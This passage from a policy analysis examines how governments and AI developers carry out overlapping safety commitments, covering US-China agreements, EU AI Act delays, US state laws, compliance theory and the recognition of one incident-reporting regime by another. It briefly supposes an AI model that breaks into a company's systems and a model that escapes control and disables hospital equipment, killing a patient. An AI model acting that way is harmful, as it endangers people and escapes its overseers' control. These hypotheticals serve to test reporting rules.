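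Governments are more cautious when a text will bind them. Only one signatory of the Council of Europe's AI convention had ratified it by late October. Governments could show support immediately by signing, but ratifying would commit them to duties that a court might later interpret. Slow parliaments may also explain the delay, since the convention opened for signature only in September 2024.

### Choosing a forum

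At talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024, China advocated the United Nations as the "main channel" for governing AI, according to a Chinese government account on gov.cn. China has a vote in the General Assembly and many partners there among developing countries, but it is not a member of the G7, so it had no part in writing the Hiroshima code.

In July 2026 China set up its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at that month's conference in Shanghai. These are probably the other founding members, since 29 states initially signed the founding agreement. China has not left the UN process, so it has added a forum rather than switched from one to another.

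France has used even more forums. It hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, agreed with China in December 2025 to cooperate on AI, put AI on the agenda of its G7 summit in Evian, and launched the Paris Call in November 2026. Kirton describes such meetings as a form of competition, in which individual G7 members promote their own approaches and claim leadership.

Both cases fit Raustiala and Victor's prediction that states will take a question to the forum where they expect the best answer. But a government may also add a forum because the existing ones exclude countries or companies it wants to involve. The Paris Call brought in companies, which cannot join the G7, and the Shanghai organization brought in poorer states. A stronger test would be whether a government uses the new forum to avoid a commitment it made in the old one. Neither case clearly shows this, because the older texts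 committed governments to little.

### The EU's postponement

A government can also keep a demanding rule and delay it. The EU has done this with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The original Act would have applied most of these rules from August 2026 and extended them to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the first date by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

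The EU kept the original schedule for its rules on the most powerful models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. The amendments that postponed other rules also added a ban, from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without a person's consent.

Nobody can breach a rule before it applies, so a postponement lowers the demands on companies without creating a record of non-compliance. A postponement can also affect a separate commitment. The EU is relying on the AI Act to apply the Council of Europe convention to private companies, but the convention could enter into force as early as April 2027, eight months before the Act's first high-risk rules apply. The EU might then have to use other parts of the Act, or other laws, to carry out some of its treaty duties.

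### The United States: Washington against the states

The federal government represents the United States at summits, but individual states have written the country's main binding safety rules for frontier developers. Federal officials have tried to stop them for more than a year. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and dropped it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules and having the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state rules interfered with the commission's work.

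President Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible restrictions on federal funding. In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. These steps put pressure on the states but did not repeal any of their laws.

US states kept legislating. New York's Senate approved the RAISE Act while Congress was discussing the moratorium, and the governor signed it in the same month as Trump's order. California's governor signed SB 53 two months after the Action Plan threatened states' funding. Illinois is the clearest case, because its governor signed SB 315 almost seven months after the order.

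Federal pressure may still have led legislators in other states to weaken their bills or never introduce them, which a list of enacted laws would not show. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed and that laws closer to existing industry practice passed, but it attributed much of this to lobbying and other pressure within the states.

The administration's position shifted after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would let companies release models with serious security implications only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June created a voluntary framework in which participating companies give the government access to their models before release.

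The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The same administration used binding powers when it saw a threat to national security. In June it issued an export control, which a company cannot decline, barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's most powerful models.

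This conflict makes it harder to judge how the United States carries out its international commitments. The Hiroshima code, which the federal government helped write, encourages developers to share information about incidents. Among American laws on frontier models, only state laws require this. If Congress overrode them without creating a similar requirement, American developers would be under less pressure to follow a code that the federal government still formally supports.

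### China's rules at home

China regulates AI nationally, mostly through separate measures for particular kinds of service. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists rules on generative AI services, the labeling of AI-generated content, and chatbots that imitate human interaction. In May 2026 Chinese regulators added guidance on AI agents.

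A group of Chinese companies has also signed a voluntary domestic pledge, the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitment", organized by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. The pledge does not cancel the Seoul commitments, so if Zhipu AI, MiniMax or 01.AI signed it, the company would still be committed to producing the safety framework that METR found missing.

The Chinese government is not a party to these company pledges, so it cannot break them. Its own international commitments on AI safety are mostly political, like those of the United States. The two governments have made some of the most recent ones to each other.

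### What the United States and China wrote down

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, after Trump visited China, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The September 2026 summit in Washington produced more specific texts. The White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, contains three points:

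- The two countries established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits".
- The next exchange would take place by November 2026.
- The countries agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

Quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that China's State Council published almost the same sentences a day later. The main difference is the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, but the Chinese text calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments described this agreement on a name differently, so outsiders should be careful with any agreement that only one of them has described.

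The matching sentences are good evidence of what both governments accepted, but they commit them to little. Each government can keep the promise of a dialogue by attending a meeting. The promise of a channel has no deadline, and the published sentences do not define an incident or require either country to report one. If a US laboratory's model broke into a Chinese company's systems, Washington could stay silent without clearly breaking the agreement.

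### What their leaders said

Trump's remarks around the September summit suggested that he did not want the talks to restrict American developers. Before the summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi instead spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control". After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

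On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These were one official's expectations, and the September texts did not mention testing.

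Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. If their talks count as the "next exchange", both governments kept the only promise in the September texts that had a date.

The next day, Bessent announced a more important agreement in a television interview. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

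The two versions would lead to different results. Suppose an autonomous drone chose and attacked a single vehicle without an operator's approval. The attack would break a rule covering any military decision, but it might be allowed under a rule covering only major operations.

China's state news agency described the meeting in broader terms. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes its report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted passage is compatible with Bessent's account, but it does not mention military decisions and reports only what Xi proposed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

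Outsiders cannot yet assess compliance with the spoken agreement because they don't know which decisions it covers. It may still influence military planners in both countries, and leaders sometimes settle a principle before officials draft the details. The September promises are easier to check but less demanding.

The two governments competed throughout. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the competition would not affect the military agreement.

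### A comparison of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's report, published in November 2026, examines what countries have built rather than individual promises. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the report. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. Other contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from foreign organizations such as the British Standards Institution. Readers might therefore worry that the report favors China, but its criteria are published, so others can repeat the assessment.

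The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public information up to August 31, 2026. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on every indicator, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D (lowest). They did not calculate national totals or rank the countries.

On the indicator for laws and policies, for example, a country with a national AI strategy and ethical principles, but no AI-specific rules, gets a C. Binding rules, or even a dedicated law that is not yet in force, raise it to a B. To reach an A, the country must also have investigated, penalized or taken similar action against a specific AI product. An S requires the strategy, the principles, a general AI law, duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on synthetic content, and a decision such as a penalty or a ban.

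This indicator is a harder test than the G20 one because governments cannot reach its top tiers by holding discussions. But as in the study of the White House commitments, a "no" means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a secretive government may look less prepared than it is.

The counting rules credit EU regulations separately to France, Germany and Italy, so one European law can improve the results of three of the 24 countries. State and provincial laws can count too, so the United States can get credit for California's SB 53, although the federal government opposes such laws.

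The report counts a tier of S or A as a "relatively stable" arrangement. The share of ratings at that level was 51% for institutions and organization, 36% for verification and compliance, 34% for technical safety and evaluation, and 27% for accountability, which includes responsibility for AI agents and open models. High-income countries did better overall, but the low- and lower-middle-income group contained only Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

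Countries were also better at joining international bodies than at practical cooperation. Fourteen of the 24 had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation methods. Only seven had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises, and six for reporting incidents and near misses.

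## Why do parallel commitments go unimplemented?

Many parallel commitments on AI safety share the weakness that nobody is responsible for checking whether the government or company keeps its promise. Scholars of international law disagree about how much this matters. They have offered three main explanations of why states do or don't keep their promises, and each suggests a different remedy. They developed all three for single treaties, so the explanations need some additions before they apply to a developer or government with several commitments on the same subject.

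### Unclear rules, limited capacity and delay

Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume in *On Compliance* that states generally tend to keep their treaties, though they admit nobody can prove this. They think it plausible for three reasons. Reconsidering every commitment takes officials' time, so following the rule is the normal course. States need not join a treaty that goes against their interests. And governments, like people, mostly feel obliged to obey the law.

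If so, most failures have some cause other than a decision to cheat. Chayes and Chayes suggest three:

1. The wording is too general to settle a particular case, so a state acts in good faith on a reading that others reject.
2. The state lacks the money, expertise or administration to do what it promised. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help.
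3. Social and economic change takes time, so a count taken soon after signing can be misleading.

Chayes and Chayes don't expect perfect compliance. Just as American police tolerate drivers slightly over the speed limit, treaty members decide through politics how much deviation to accept. Their remedies are to resolve disputes about what a treaty means, help weak administrations and make each state's conduct visible to the others. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organize and of doubtful use. They prefer persistent questioning, which removes a state's excuses one by one until it must either comply or openly break its word.

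The main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the national territory, and this one was 700 kilometers from the nearest border. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States had also made progress on future arms agreements conditional on the outcome, so the case doesn't show that questioning alone was enough to end the breach.

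### Shallow promises and enforcement

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that compliance is generally high but dispute what this proves. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals. The orchestras switch to easier music, so she counts no more wrong notes at concerts than before and wrongly concludes that rehearsals are useless.

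The argument about treaties has the same structure. States choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so most treaties require little change. A state gains little by breaking such a shallow promise, so it keeps the promise even if nobody would punish a breach. High compliance without enforcement is therefore not evidence that states would keep deeper promises on the same terms.

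Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. If one country cheats, the other stops cooperating for a time. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if this punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

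Both sides cite the rules on oil tankers as evidence. For decades, treaties limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and captains often ignored the limits. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule made violations easier to see and allowed ports to detain violators at the same time, so the case can't show which change mattered more.

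Downs and colleagues also concede that states may cooperate more deeply without much enforcement if changes in technology, prices or ideas make cheating less attractive.

### A game with one standard, then two

A simple game shows the enforcement argument. Suppose a developer has promised strong security for its model weights. The full measures cost $10 million a year, so the developer gains $10 million by breaking the promise. Each year there is a 20% chance that an authority finds out, in which case the developer loses $30 million in fines and canceled contracts. (All these numbers are invented.) A developer that cares only about money breaks its promise if:

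gain from breaking the promise > chance of detection × penalty

The expected penalty is 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of keeping the promise, so the developer breaks it. It would keep the promise if the penalty were above $50 million or the chance of detection above one in three. It would also keep a shallower promise that cost $2 million under the same enforcement. An observer who saw only the shallow promise would find full compliance and might wrongly conclude that the enforcement was strong enough for the deeper one.

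We now add a second, weaker standard on the same subject, which requires only background checks and a list of people with access to the weights. These cost $3 million and are already part of the full measures. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost for each choice, with the cheapest in bold.

| What the second standard adds | No measures | Weaker measures only | Full measures |
|---|---|---|---|
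| No second standard | **$6 million** | $9 million | $10 million |
| A pledge that nobody checks | **$6 million** | $9 million | $10 million |
| Its own expected penalty of $5 million | $11 million | **$9 million** | $10 million |
| No penalty, but inspections that raise the chance of detection to 40% | $12 million | $15 million | **$10 million** |

A pledge that no one checks has no effect. If a weaker standard has its own penalty, the developer takes the weaker measures but still breaks the stronger promise. A second standard that brings inspections has the largest effect, even without a penalty, because inspectors who come to see the access list may also notice other missing measures.

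A second standard can also undo compliance. Suppose the chance of detection is 40%, so the developer takes the full measures. If the authority must divide its staff between two standards and the chance of detection falls to 30%, the expected penalty drops to $9 million and the developer takes no measures. Or suppose the authority halves the fine for any developer that meets the weaker standard. The weaker measures then cost $3 million plus an expected penalty of $6 million, so the developer takes only those.

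Maximum fines differ widely. SB 53's is $1 million per violation, so a company that avoided $10 million in costs by not complying would still save money even if it were certain to be fined for one violation. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, so a 2% chance of the maximum fine would outweigh the same $10 million saving.

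The game leaves out habit and a sense of duty, which Chayes and Chayes consider important. It also leaves out reputation, unless we count lost trust as part of the penalty. A developer may therefore keep a promise that the formula predicts it will break. Anthropic's voluntary limits on access to its Mythos model may be an example.

### Promises that attract those who would comply anyway

Signatories may behave better than non-signatories because of traits they had before signing. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares judging a treaty by its signatories' behavior to testing a drug by letting patients choose whether to take it. Those who take the drug differ from those who don't, so comparing their health afterwards cannot show whether it works.

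She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of their observations and nonsignatories in 76%. But countries that eventually signed had mostly changed their behavior beforehand. The share of these countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the few years before they signed.

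An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences, such as economic growth, and found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein also tried to control for differences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, by estimating how far the unmeasured factors behind signing also affected later behavior. She found that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in its first year without them and had almost no effect after that. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the effect in the standard model to selection.

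Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select its members and constrain them. A government may remove its restrictions before signing because it knows it will soon be bound, in which case the treaty caused the earlier change too. They also found that one of von Stein's variables predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes estimates from her method unreliable.

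Von Stein had also changed several other parts of the model. When Simmons and Hopkins held those constant, correcting for selection reduced the estimated effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second. They then compared signatories with similar nonsignatories and found effects close to Simmons's original estimates. Both sides accept that selection occurs, but the size of the remaining effect depends heavily on the method.

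Selection works best when joining is difficult. The IMF usually discouraged countries from signing until they had removed most of their restrictions. The Seoul commitments had no such test. Companies could join before they had written a safety framework, so the list did little to separate those that intended to comply from those that only wanted to appear on it. The Council of Europe's AI convention is much harder to join because it requires ratification, which only the EU has completed so far. The EU already had a law it could use to apply the treaty, which fits the selection account.

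### Nobody has the job of checking

Chayes and Chayes assume that treaty members meet, question one another and decide what level of compliance they will accept. Many parallel commitments on AI provide for no such meetings. Wang and colleagues found that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the promises it obtained in 2023 or to tell the public about them.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is only slightly better. Companies promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. They should still share details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The text does not name anyone to collect or judge this information.

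When nobody checks a commitment, companies can repeat it without showing that they have kept it, as some did with the promise to protect model weights. The promise was part of the White House commitments in 2023, and the Seoul text repeated it in May 2024. Of the 11 companies that scored zero on weight security in the White House study, four had also signed in Seoul: Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Meta. By the end of 2024, seven months after Seoul, none of the four had published evidence that met any of the study's three indicators.

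The companies may have had good security and kept it private. The promise covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it matters less for companies that publish theirs, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Wang and colleagues add that some White House signatories largely don't develop models. Limited capacity is a poor explanation for Meta's and Nvidia's scores of zero, since both are among the richest companies in the world.

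When several forums deal with one subject, each can assume that another is checking. Suppose five forums each have a 30% chance of examining a certain promise. If they act independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them does so. If each relies on the others and its own chance falls to 5%, the combined chance is only 23%, lower than for a single forum that knew it was alone. (These figures are also invented.)

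The texts give officials some reason to expect that someone else will check compliance. The White House commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody was assigned to decide when that had happened. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) noted that the declaration from the February 2026 New Delhi summit had no accountability mechanisms, and looked to the UN's dialogue in Geneva to supply them. Minutes or interviews would be needed to show that officials neglected a check because they expected someone else to do it.

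### The Seoul deadline

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. That summit would have been a natural occasion to review the results, but the commitments did not provide for one. By December 2025, four of the 16 original signatories had not published a framework: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

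Ambiguity explains little. The commitments leave much open about what a framework should contain, but a company that publishes no framework cannot be relying on a different reading of the text. Limited capacity is also a doubtful explanation, because a modest document would have been enough. Cohere met the deadline with a framework that Stelling and colleagues scored at only 8%. Delay is a good explanation for xAI, which finished its framework six months late, but it becomes less convincing for the other four each month.

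The lack of any penalty could explain the four failures, but most of the original signatories published a framework even though they faced no penalty either. Some of them already had one, which fits the selection account. Others may have wanted to protect their reputation or prepare for the EU's rules. Downs and colleagues would probably call the promise to publish shallow. Counting published documents does not test the deeper promise in the same text, to hold back models that are too dangerous.

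### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also changed the subject of the summits where they made their promises. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China and others acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI and agreed to work together on it, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. The next summit, six months later, added the company commitments but dropped the word "safety" from its name, which was the AI Seoul Summit. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

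CEPA's *AI Summitry* reports that the New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley text repeats both. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the New Delhi declaration does call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and that 86 countries and two international organizations supported it. The declaration contained only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments.

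Companies were also given a new set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, they are to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" by studying how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed*. A company could do this without working on the framework it had promised in Seoul.

The G7's turn toward AI adoption in 2025 was similar. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) notes that the leaders at that year's meeting in Canada mostly ignored the most advanced models, although the G7 had pioneered the Hiroshima code.

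The summits' organization makes such changes easy. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Each host can choose a theme that suits it, and no permanent staff brings unfinished promises to the next meeting. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports concern that New Delhi's new charters and coalitions duplicated existing ones while earlier summits' promises lacked follow-through.

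A wider agenda also has advantages. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) counted 29 governments supporting the Bletchley declaration and described the New Delhi agenda as more focused on the public interest than earlier ones. Many poorer countries care more about access to AI than about the risks of models they do not build. A summit that discussed only those risks would probably attract fewer of these countries.

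It is also hard to show that the new agenda caused the failures. The Seoul deadline fell at the Paris summit, so companies that missed it had failed before the New Delhi summit changed the agenda further. The British and American AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 but kept testing models, and the American one signed agreements with three more companies in 2026. Work with its own staff seems to survive a change of agenda better than promises that depend on the next summit.

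Governments can also revisit an old subject, as some did in the Paris Call of November 2026, but the Paris Call does not settle what happens to companies that missed the Seoul deadline. Mistral signed it, though as of METR's December 2025 list the company had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### Too few people to report and to check

Every new commitment can require someone to write a report and someone else to read it. Chayes and Chayes note that people generally attribute missing treaty reports to low priority or weak administration. Both problems could get worse when several forums ask for similar reports, because the same few officials may have to write them all.

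Having too many duties doesn't explain well why developers leave commitments unimplemented. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have some of the heaviest reporting duties and also publish some of the most detailed safety documents. Three of the four companies that missed the Seoul deadline entirely (Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were not among the developers with the most obligations in Europe and the United States. Too many duties may still lower the quality of reports, but no available study has measured this.

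Overload is a more plausible explanation for governments with small administrations. In the World Internet Conference's comparison, countries were better at joining international bodies than at reporting incidents. That could reflect a shortage of staff or a lack of interest. One way to tell would be to offer technical help, as the Montreal Protocol's members did, and see whether reporting improves.

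Regulators have a similar problem, even when they have strong legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in late July that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates advanced models for the EU. This is probably the safety team that Soares counted at 38 in August. The AI Office then sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, roughly one for each person in the unit. The Office has other staff, but it also has to assess safety frameworks and follow up incidents.

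Staff numbers alone are a poor guide to how likely a regulator is to detect broken commitments. In the White House study, four researchers scored 16 companies on all 30 indicators, but they could use only what the companies had published. The AI Office can demand internal documents and access to models, so it could learn more about a single company than they could. The staff shortage will matter most for checks that need expert work, such as judging whether a developer's tests would reveal a dangerous capability, and less for those an official can do in minutes, such as confirming that a safety framework exists.

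### Competitive pressure or vague wording?

A developer might neglect a promise because keeping it would help its rivals, or because nobody can tell what the promise requires. Either reason could apply to weight security. Strict controls cost money and can slow researchers, while the Seoul text asks companies only "to invest in cybersecurity" and sets no minimum. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

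Promises that are vague but cheap, or precise but costly, are more informative. The table sorts four commitments in this way.

| | Cheap to keep | Costly to keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise** | Seoul deadline: 10 of the 16 original signatories had published a full framework by December 2025 | EU training-data summaries: none found from OpenAI, Google or xAI by March 2026 |
| **Vague** | G7 promise of 2019 to "continue to explore ways" to advance work on AI: 100% | Model-weight security: average score of 17% |

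Compliance is higher in the first column than in the second, whether the wording is precise or vague, which suggests that cost matters more than precision. But the four results come from different actors and measures, and three of them count only what companies published. The training-data summaries may be costly because they invite copyright claims, which is not quite the same as pressure from competitors. Almost any activity satisfies the G7 promise, so its perfect score may only show that vague wording can hide inaction.

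The two explanations are connected, because a company that fears its rivals has a reason to ask for vague wording. Several safety frameworks measure a company's risk relative to its competitors', which suggests that competition has influenced the promises themselves. Governments face competitive pressure too. Shamir and Khullar link the G7's change of agenda to countries competing to profit from AI. Vague wording in the Bletchley declaration would not explain why its signatories later preferred to discuss growth.

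Researchers could better identify the cause if only one condition changed at a time. For example, the Seoul signatories could agree on an exact checklist for securing model weights, with no new penalty. If companies that had done little then met it, vagueness was probably the main obstacle. If they still did little, cost or competition would be a more likely explanation. A government could also make an existing promise binding on all competitors at once without changing its wording. Better compliance would then suggest that competitive pressure had been the obstacle, but fear of a fine could also explain the improvement. Researchers would therefore also need to check whether companies with fewer rivals had complied earlier.

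Company records could help show, without any new rule, whether competition or vague wording is the main cause. If it is competition, the records should show developers shortening tests or granting security exceptions more often just before or after a rival releases a model. If it is vagueness, these lapses should occur mostly where requirements are unclear, regardless of what rivals are doing, and the records should show staff asking what the requirements meant. Drafts of the commitments would also show whether companies had asked for the vague wording. Outsiders have seen few of these records, but a regulator with the power to demand documents could ask for them.

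## Can compliance with one standard count towards another?

A developer that answers to several regulators would save work if one of them accepted what it had already done for another. Whether a regulator can safely do this depends on what the two standards require. Complying with standard B guarantees compliance with standard A only if:

- B applies in every case where A applies, and
- B requires at least as much as A on every point that A regulates.

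Complying with standard B guarantees compliance with standard A only if B covers every requirement in A. If A has six requirements and B has stricter versions of only five, a developer can do everything in B and still violate A.

New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days, but the New York law is narrower in scope. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic research. SB 53 does not expressly set either limit, although California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply to conduct outside the state.

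If a developer trains and sells a frontier model in California but keeps it out of New York, it can leave a critical safety incident unreported without breaking New York law, but it would still violate SB 53. Compliance with SB 53 doesn't guarantee compliance in New York either. When both laws cover a model, a report filed on day ten meets California's deadline but misses New York's by a week.

Reporting everything within 72 hours would solve the timing problem, but the developer must still file in both states unless one of them accepts the other's report.

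### Legal devices for recognizing another standard

The recognition clause in SB 53 lets developers replace a state duty with a federal one. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, sets out the procedure:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document on catastrophic risk. Its standards for incident reporting must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's.
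2. The Office may then adopt a regulation that designates the federal document.
3. A developer declares to the Office that it intends to comply through that document.
4. California treats the developer as meeting the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones.
5. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates SB 53.
6. The Office must revoke the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

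The fifth step can make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. A large developer that has chosen this route could owe California a fine for ignoring the guidance.

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, authorities must presume that a provider following a "harmonised standard" meets the requirements the standard covers, though they can still prove otherwise. This rule is called a presumption of conformity. To create a harmonised standard, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard for part of the Act and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An ISO standard creates this presumption only if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission publishes the reference.

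An approved code of practice is a weaker substitute for a harmonised standard. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the EU's Code adequate in August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models may use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. However, following the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards.

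In an equivalence decision, one government accepts another country's rules as good enough. For example, if the European Commission decides that a country protects personal data adequately, companies can send Europeans' data there without extra safeguards. Such decisions are unilateral and may not last. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two that covered the United States, in 2015 and 2020. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar rule in aviation. China accepts a foreign pilot's license if the requirements for it meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

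Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own rules but accepts the other's approvals or test results. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission's system for testing electrical products does not allow participating jurisdictions to repeat each other's tests. Article 39 of the AI Act allows a related arrangement, in which a testing body outside the EU may assess high-risk systems if its country has an agreement with the EU. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no such provision.

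### The clauses in California, New York and Illinois

All three American laws have recognition clauses, but the clauses cover only federal rules. None of the laws accepts a report filed in another state or in Europe.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates a federal rule | Office of Emergency Services, if it chooses | Office in the Department of Financial Services, if it chooses | Emergency Management Agency, which must consult the attorney general |
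| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| What federal compliance can replace | Incident-reporting duties | Incident-reporting duties | Duties under the whole act, as far as the federal rule covers them |
| Copy of each federal report to the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |

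Cooley describes New York's procedure as mirroring California's, but SB 53 does not require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* calls the Illinois approach broader because it extends to safety frameworks and audits. WSGR Data Advisor notes that a federal standard must match Illinois on these subjects to qualify. The Illinois General Assembly's final text supports both descriptions. Illinois offers developers more relief than the other two states, but a federal standard must meet all of the state's conditions together.

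Suppose Congress required developers to report the same incidents within five days but did not require audits. California could designate the federal law because the federal deadline would be shorter than the state's. New York's deadline is 72 hours, so its officials would have to decide whether five days was "substantially equivalent". Illinois could not designate the law because it would not require audits. A developer might therefore file one report that satisfied both the federal government and California, and separate reports in New York and Illinois.

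If Congress chose a two-day deadline instead, New York could designate the federal law too, and the developer would send the state a copy of the federal report. Illinois would still require a separate report.

Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires reports of escaped models, so the states have had little to designate so far. The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 might count as a guidance document. However, their broad definition of an incident would not be enough without equivalent reporting requirements, and Illinois would also require equivalent audits.

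The recognition clauses may also help state laws survive a challenge in court. If Congress passed a law on frontier AI without saying whether it replaced state laws, a judge might infer that it did because the two conflicted. Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses weaken that argument, since developers could satisfy the states by following the federal rule. The clauses would not protect state laws that Congress expressly overrode.

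### A report filed with the EU AI Office

Suppose a Californian developer loses control of a frontier model, which disables equipment in a European hospital, and a patient dies. The developer has signed the EU Code and sends the AI Office a full report on the fourth day. It still has to report to California, for three reasons:

- SB 53 requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the developer has told only the European AI Office.
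- California can designate only US federal rules, so an EU rule cannot qualify however strict it is.
- The developer has not declared that it will comply through another standard, and California has no procedure for making such a declaration about an EU rule.

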